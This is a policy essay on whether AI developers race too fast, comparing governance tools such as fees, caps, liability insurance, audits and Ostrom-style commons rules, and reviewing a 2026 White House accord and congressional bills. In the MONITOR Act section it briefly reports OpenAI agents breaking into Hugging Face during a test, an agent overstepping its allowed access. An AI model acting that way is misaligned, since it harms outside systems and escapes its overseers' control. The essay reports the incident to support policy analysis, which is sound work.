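Strümke and colleagues want AI developers to adopt a professional code like those in medicine, so that an engineer who refuses unethical work can expect her colleagues to refuse it too. They think this would also help companies, because no company could do such work if nobody were willing to. But almost every engineer would have to follow the code. If 1,000 engineers can do a job that needs 20, and 95 percent of them refuse, the company still has 50 to choose from. Medical codes have more force partly because a doctor who breaks one can lose the license to practice, while most software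 engineers don't need a license.

Employees who disagree with their managers can also sign public letters or resign, as some did in 2026. An outsider who sees only the company's decisions may conclude that everyone there wants to race.

### Do private and collective interests really diverge?

All these explanations assume that what is good for an AI developer differs from what is good for everyone. Sharpe (2025) suggested in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that people might all privately consider the race madness, yet none wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett disputed this in a reply.

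Barnett argued that a developer can't dump the risk of extinction on outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river. If AI kills everyone, it also kills the company's engineers and investors. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and new medicines, also spread far beyond the company that first develops the technology. Each developer therefore already weighs many of the same risks and benefits that society would. On this view, developers move at different speeds mainly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much economic growth is worth.

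He later accepted that competition speeds up progress, and that a small lead can separate a hugely profitable company from a bankrupt one. But he doubted that these pressures make the pace much faster than is best for society. Other pressures slow it. A politician who restricts AI may get credit for being careful, while everyone bears the harm, such as a delayed cure for a disease.

Barnett is a founder of the AI company Mechanize and acknowledges that he stands to profit from his views, though he says he formed them first. The argument still deserves an answer, because the earlier example of a harmful release left out any benefits to outsiders. The developer gained 1 and bore 10 percent of the harm, so it would have accepted any harm below 10. Whether that is too much depends on what other people gain:

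| Benefit to outsiders | Total benefit | Largest harm worth accepting for society | Largest harm the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

When outsiders gain 9, the developer receives 10 percent of the benefit and bears 10 percent of the harm, so its interests match society's. When outsiders gain 19, the developer is too cautious. So Barnett is right that bearing a small share of the harm doesn't prove a developer is moving too fast. The original release, with a harm of 3, would be good for society if outsiders gained more than 2.

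But a race mostly affects when people get the benefits. If a rival would have released a similar model a month later, outsiders gain only one month of earlier access. Suppose that month is worth 1 to them, and that the developer also gains 1, of which 0.8 is taken from the rival. The total benefit of rushing is then only 1.2, but the developer would still accept an added harm of almost 10.

People who share a danger can still face different choices. An AI executive and a nurse may be equally likely to die in a catastrophe, but the executive stands to gain far more money and power from winning the race.

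Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, made a related objection on the forum. He thinks each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already doing. A company whose models are months behind might lose money on every sale while its competitors make large profits, so it has a strong reason to accept a little more risk. Its rivals then treat the higher level of risk as normal and add to it. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with powerful AI. Shulman believes that without this competition, most leaders who expect to build such systems would want a year or two for safety work.

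Gan's model supports the objection. A catastrophe in the model destroys every company's stake, much as Barnett describes, and three companies race anyway:

| Case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm from its own research but still competes for the prize | 33% |
| Each counts a third of that harm, but arriving early wins no extra prize | 12% |
| All follow a common pace that is best for them jointly | 6% |

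The 75 percent figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's example, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the percentages. Both the externality and the contest for the prize make the race more dangerous, and in this example removing the contest helps more than removing the externality.

Other models differ on whether a larger shared danger makes rivals more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a company that waits suffers just as much from a rival's failure as from its own, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk rules out endless racing. Barnett's case is stronger if waiting makes a company safer.

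Barnett also proposed a test of his view. If companies wanted to go slower but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for limits on everyone, and he knew of no such lobbying in 2025. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Bueno de Mesquita explaining that common rules can relieve companies of pressure to cut safety. The executives' September 2026 calls to slow down are evidence against Barnett. They are not conclusive, because the companies have not accepted a binding limit on speed and some people in the industry have spent heavily to block state AI rules.

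Even if Barnett is right that developers mainly disagree about the facts, the race could still be too fast. Suppose four developers think the next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth puts the chance at 0.1 percent. The fifth will build it even if it cares about everyone's welfare as much as its own. The other four can't protect themselves by slowing down, and the fifth has little reason to sign an agreement that it thinks would only delay new medicines. Better evidence about the danger might change its mind, whereas a fisher who overfishes may already know how few fish are left.

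## Choosing a governance tool from the diagnosis

Better evidence might persuade a developer that underestimates the danger to hold back. Most of the other problems call for a rule, a payment or an agreement, and the right one depends on the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Example | Tool that fits | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce private good | Chips and memory | Market prices, with competition law against sellers who hold back supply | High prices curb demand and pay for new factories |
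| Shared grid | Spare generating capacity | Charges that follow the cost each user causes | A company builds only what is worth its full cost |
| Too little training | University posts and junior jobs | A levy on employers, or public funding | Firms that hire trained people help pay to train them |
| Published work that may dry up | News and programming answers | Licensing and collective bargaining | Authors have a reason to keep publishing |
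| Shared reputation | Public trust | Audits, disclosure and certification | Outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones |
| Sink | The atmosphere or a risk allowance | Caps, permits, licenses or liability | The total stays within a limit, or each user pays for the room it takes |
| Public good | Published safety research | Public funding | Nobody can charge everyone who benefits |
| The weakest developer decides the outcome | Protection of dangerous models from theft | Binding minimum standards | The rule reaches developers that would not volunteer |

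### Grids, training and published work

Charges protect a grid only if the company that causes a cost also pays it. In the earlier example, a data center's owner wanted a $100 million power line because other customers would pay $98 million of it. If the utility charged the owner the full $100 million, the owner would want the line only if it was worth more than that. Deposits can discourage speculative requests in the same way. If five utilities each required a $5 million deposit and refunded it only to projects that went ahead, a developer that applied to all five but needed one site would lose $20 million.

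Since 2017, the United Kingdom has charged large employers a training levy of 0.5 percent of their wage bill, which they can recover by training apprentices. A firm that only hires people other firms trained still pays the levy. But many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff, so a levy meant to save junior jobs would have to fund training only for beginners.

Website owners have little leverage if they bargain alone, because an AI developer can do without any one small site. If 10,000 sites negotiate together, a developer that refuses to pay loses all their future writing. Songwriters bargain collectively through organizations such as ASCAP, founded in New York in 1914, that sell radio stations and bars one license for a huge catalog of songs and divide the money among the writers.

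Authors also need to know who used their work. The CLEAR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced in February, would require developers to give the US Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works used to train a new model before releasing the model. A yearly fee that ends when a site stops publishing would encourage new writing more than a single payment for the site's archive.

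A binding minimum standard raises the lowest safety effort, which a subsidy can leave unchanged. The five developers in the earlier example had safety efforts of 9, 7, 7, 6 and 2. A grant that raised the best effort from 9 to 12 might produce a breakthrough, but the lowest would still be 2. A binding minimum of 6 would triple the lowest effort, and only one company would have to change. If the standard were voluntary, the four companies that already met it could sign without changing anything, and the fifth could refuse.

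### A price or a limit?

Regulators who want less of something harmful can charge a fee for each unit or limit the total. If they knew exactly what it would cost companies to cut back, they could get the same result either way. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which does better when they don't know. The advantage of a fee over a limit is

(σ²/2c²)(c − b)

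σ² is the variance of the uncertainty about companies' costs. The slope of marginal cost, c, measures how quickly further cuts become more expensive. The steepness of marginal benefit, b, measures how quickly they become less valuable. A positive result favors a fee and a negative one favors a limit, so what matters is whether b is smaller or larger than c.

Suppose regulators expect the best cut to be 10 units. They can require a cut of 10 or set a fee that should produce it. Let c be 1, and suppose that each unit turns out to cost companies 1 more than the regulators expected. Under the limit, companies still cut 10 units. Under the fee, they stop at 9, because any further cut would cost more than paying the fee. The best cut is now somewhere in between, and its position depends on b:

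| | Steep benefit (b = 4) | Flat benefit (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut, given the true cost | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Cut under the limit | 10 | 10 |
| Cut under the fee | 9 | 9 |
| Loss to society from the limit | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Loss to society from the fee | 1.6 | 0.025 |
| Advantage of the fee | −1.5 | +0.375 |

The loss in each case is half of (b + c) times the squared distance from the best cut. If costs are 1 lower than expected, both tools miss the best cut by the same distances in the other direction. When the two outcomes are equally likely, σ² is 1, and Weitzman's formula also gives −1.5 and +0.375.

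Carbon dioxide from data centers resembles the flat case. Warming depends on emissions accumulated over many decades, so emitting a little more or less in one year hardly changes the harm from the next tonne, and a carbon price works well. A power grid on a hot afternoon resembles the steep case, because extra demand does little harm until the reserve runs out and blackouts begin. Limiting how many large users may connect before new plants open is safer than charging a fee that might turn out too low. The same applies to security teams that are already handling nearly as many attacks as they can.

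It is harder to choose a tool for catastrophic risk. An increase from 1 to 2 percent adds about as much expected harm as one from 2 to 3 percent, so each percentage point of reduction has about the same benefit, which seems to favor a fee. But the fee would depend on risk estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a developer with a 1 percent yearly risk would owe $100 billion a year and one with a 0.1 percent risk would owe $10 billion, but nobody can reliably tell those two developers apart.

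Regulators would instead have to control something they can observe, such as how much computing power a developer uses for training or how far it lets AI improve its own successors. The danger may rise sharply beyond some level of either, which favors a limit over a price, but Weitzman's rule doesn't help regulators find that level. Uncertainty about the harm affects both tools equally, so it doesn't change which one is better unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs.

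### Liability and insurance

Under liability, companies pay for harm after it happens, so regulators don't need to estimate the risk in advance. Liability fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $2.5 billion in damage a year. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $250 million a year, and the company doesn't take it.

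If the law made the company insure against the full $500 billion, taking the precaution would cut a risk-based premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, which would cover the precaution's cost. With only $100 billion of cover, the company would save $500 million on its premium and $250 million on its own potential losses, still less than the precaution costs. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium regardless of its precautions, cover would make the company less careful because somebody else would pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard.

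Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough inspecting, pricing and safety research to outweigh moral hazard. Insurers have the best chance with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because the market does least to discourage these. Trout thinks insurance could make leading AI developers more careful but probably won't without government help. Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialized mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The mandate would bar pure captives (insurers owned by the company they cover), because paying one is much like moving money between a firm's own accounts.

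Trout lists several problems that insurance might correct, including the damage that an AI version of Three Mile Island would do to the whole industry's shared reputation. A mutual insurer could help because its owners would pay for one another's accidents and would therefore want it to inspect every member. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator in the country may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor.

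Such a policy would pay the victims of an accident, not other developers that lost customers because of it. It would protect developers' shared reputation only by making accidents rarer. Trout also acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. A single mutual insurer would have no rival to undercut, but it would still have to set premiums without a record of AI catastrophes, and no insurer can pay out after human extinction. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the market for such insurance but did not fund the research.

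### Could AI companies govern themselves as Ostrom's herders did?

Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource tended to have. A few large companies in rival countries have some of them at best:

| Design principle | Among leading American developers | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and to who may use it | Few companies can train the largest models, but nobody has set a risk allowance | No agreed limits |
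| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Mostly the same promises for very different companies | No common rules |
| A say for the people whom the rules affect | Companies have one, while the public depends on legislators | Each government decides for its own side |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Just beginning | No shared inspectors |
| Small penalties at first, larger ones later | Mostly missing | Trade restrictions, which punish without an agreed rule |
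| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Mainly the courts | Diplomacy |
| Freedom to organize | Competition law makes some agreements risky | Either government can overrule its companies |
| Several layers of organization | Companies, states and a federal government | No authority above the two countries |

People could create the governance arrangements that American AI companies lack. In Ostrom's cases, monitors were users of the shared resource or answered to the users as a group. An auditor hired by one AI company answers to that company, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations answers to all the utilities it inspects. Penalties could also start small. Farmers who take water out of turn may pay a token fine the first time and lose access only after repeated offenses. A developer that reports an incident late could face a modest fine, then closer inspection, and only later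 an order to stop training.

The gaps are much harder to fill between the two countries. Ostrom's irrigators expected to need the canal and each other the following year, but a government that thinks AI will give one side a lasting advantage may not expect to need its rival's cooperation again. The eighth principle suggests starting with what each level can enforce. Companies would check each other's procedures, national regulators would enforce minimum standards, and a treaty would cover only the few dangers that both countries can verify.

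Garrido-Merchán uses the same eight principles to classify what he calls commons-governed AI. His taxonomy is a grid that crosses five layers a community might share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with tasks drawn from Ostrom's principles, such as setting boundaries, monitoring and resolving conflicts. A data trust belongs in the data layer, because a trustee controls people's pooled data and has a duty to act in their interests. Europe's EuroHPC program pools computing power, and the BigScience project used a public supercomputer to train an openly licensed language model.

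"Commons" here means a resource that people govern together, whether or not anyone can deplete it. Garrido-Merchán counts a layer as a commons if any part of it that matters for governance is rivalrous. Computing power qualifies under that definition, even though chips are private goods. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for choosing an institution than for deciding whether a resource is at risk.

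In the AI race, a jointly run body seems most promising for shared evaluation. Developers and universities could found one that keeps test questions secret, runs every company's models on them and publishes all the scores. This would prevent both leaked answers and the habit of publishing only the best of 27 attempts. The members would also need outside experts to check that the questions are fair.

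Shared institutions have less influence over the race itself, because the leading companies own enough computing power to ignore them. Garrido-Merchán lists this problem among the main difficulties, along with free-riding and "openwashing", in which a company exaggerates how open its models are.

### When rivals may agree

Competition law restricts many of these arrangements. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually exchange warnings about security flaws or write a common testing standard, because they still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay new models or limit research spending is much riskier legally, because it restricts what they offer their customers.

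Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court replied that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might have to make a similar argument.

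Agreements among companies to pace AI warrant suspicion because they could delay a safety feature that one company would otherwise have used to win customers from the rest. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on cleaner cars, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

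The law leaves companies several ways to cooperate. They may lobby together for a limit, and if Congress enacts it, they are obeying a law rather than colluding. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Congress can also protect particular kinds of cooperation. In July, Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, that would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. The bill would help developers defend against common attacks, but it wouldn't clearly permit an agreement on speed.

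Authors who bargain together face antitrust law, because sellers who set a price jointly look like a cartel. ASCAP, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, has operated under a court-supervised antitrust settlement since 1941. Websites that want to sell AI developers a joint license would probably need a similar settlement or an exemption.

### The White House Accord under each diagnosis

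On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

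The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed that by December 31 each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

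Outside auditors are most useful if the problem is a shared reputation, provided they apply the same tests and people can see the results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

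The auditors may also lack adequate methods. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a blueprint for federal rules relied on outside audits, severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports whose methods "do not yet exist". An auditor hired by December 31 can start by checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but that doesn't establish whether the procedures are good enough.

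If the shared resource is a risk allowance, the accord provides some of the measurement that a cap would need, but it doesn't set a cap. Each company could pass its audit while the total risk exceeded any level the public would accept. The accord also doesn't secure time to test and correct models, because a company can release a model before the auditor has finished. A requirement to finish the audit before release would secure that time.

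The list does not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, so the developer with the weakest protections may not have signed. If one poorly protected model is enough to cause a disaster, careful work by six companies does not remove the main danger.

The common deadline helps with a prisoner's dilemma. A company that hires an auditor alone spends money and staff time while its rivals keep developing, but if all six do so in the same month, none of them falls behind. However, the accord has no penalty for breaking the promise, so the companies have less reason to keep it once it becomes expensive. The internal teams could also help employees who disagree with their managers, provided the teams can take a concern directly to the board committee. A team that reports only to the head of product would be in much the same position as the engineer with the discriminatory hiring tool.

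The accord does nothing for power grids, groundwater or public websites, and it may add slightly to the shortage of safety researchers. If each company hired 20 people for its team and each auditor hired 10 more, they would need 180 people at about the same time, from a field that had only 1,000 in the earlier example. The actual number of hires may be much lower, since most of the signatories already employ safety staff.

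The accord is therefore a reasonable first step if the problem is that outsiders can't judge AI companies. If the problem is too much total risk, too little time or a careless developer outside the group, the accord mainly produces information that could support a stronger rule.

### The three proposals before Congress

None of the three main federal proposals on advanced AI is law yet. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. All would also leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how much they require:

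| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or outside use |
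| Power to limit the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |
| Diagnosis it fits best | Shared reputation | Danger from released models | Shared risk, lost time and harm to outsiders |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53. It would help outsiders judge each company, but a company that didn't mind a bad assessment could carry on unless the government blocked its model. The bill has changed since July, when supporters quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office praised uniform standards that would replace a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte, a Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version.

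The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That definition suits one large accident but would miss 100 separate incidents that each injured 20 people, though the 2,000 injuries together might overwhelm hospitals. A rule meant to protect society's capacity to absorb harm would have to add up the harm across incidents.

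Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its license fits cases where the danger begins when the public gets a model, such as a system that could help criminals build a weapon. It fits less well when the danger begins earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A check just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident. A license for each model also doesn't limit the total risk.

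The SAFE AI Act covers the most diagnoses. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which addresses harm to outsiders as long as the developer can pay. Regulators could limit how fast a developer's models improve, or restrict inputs to their development, such as computing power. They could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the government ban fully automated research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties, which would allow sanctions milder than shutting a model down.

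Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In the earlier example of five developers, that delay would use up about 70 percent of a decade's risk allowance. The limits would also apply only to developers within reach of American law, so a Chinese company could still be the weakest developer.

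A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the July statement by AI company employees. It wouldn't slow any developer down, but regulators can't enforce a limit on self-improvement until they can measure it.

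None of the three main proposals would pay for training, protect public websites or add to the reserve on a power grid. They don't need to if their aim is to prevent catastrophes, but supporters shouldn't present any of them as a remedy for everything AI competition degrades.

### Tools that protect one resource and harm another

A tool that protects one shared resource can damage another. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program calmed investors even though its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. If AI companies improved their reputation in the same way, customers and legislators would worry less, and a thin margin of safety would become harder to notice. Certification has the same risk if the auditor checks only that a company has a safety team. Regulators who judge a program by whether public confidence rises will reward companies for advertising as much as for testing.

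Strict penalties can also hide problems, because they give companies a reason not to look for them. American aviation has partly solved this since the 1970s by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA program. AI regulators could set much heavier penalties for problems that companies report late or not at all than for those they report promptly, though victims should still be able to claim compensation.

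Environmental tools conflict too. A city can save groundwater by banning evaporative cooling in data centers, but the alternatives usually need more electricity. If regulators make data centers provide their own power, the grid keeps its reserve, but if that power comes from a new gas plant, it adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

Public money for safety research may at first produce little extra research, because the number of qualified people is nearly fixed for several years. A new fund may mostly raise their pay or draw them away from teaching. Spending part of the money on doctoral places would do more good. Similarly, licensing fees for published text could keep websites open but price out university researchers, who need the same text to check AI companies' claims. An exemption for noncommercial research would avoid most of that harm.

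When no such adjustment can reconcile two aims, regulators should give more weight to the resource that recovers more slowly. Chemical companies regained investors' confidence within several years of Bhopal, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills most people. Regulators should therefore publish evidence that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, even if doing so damages trust in the whole industry. But until the developer has fixed the flaw, they should withhold technical details that would help an attacker.
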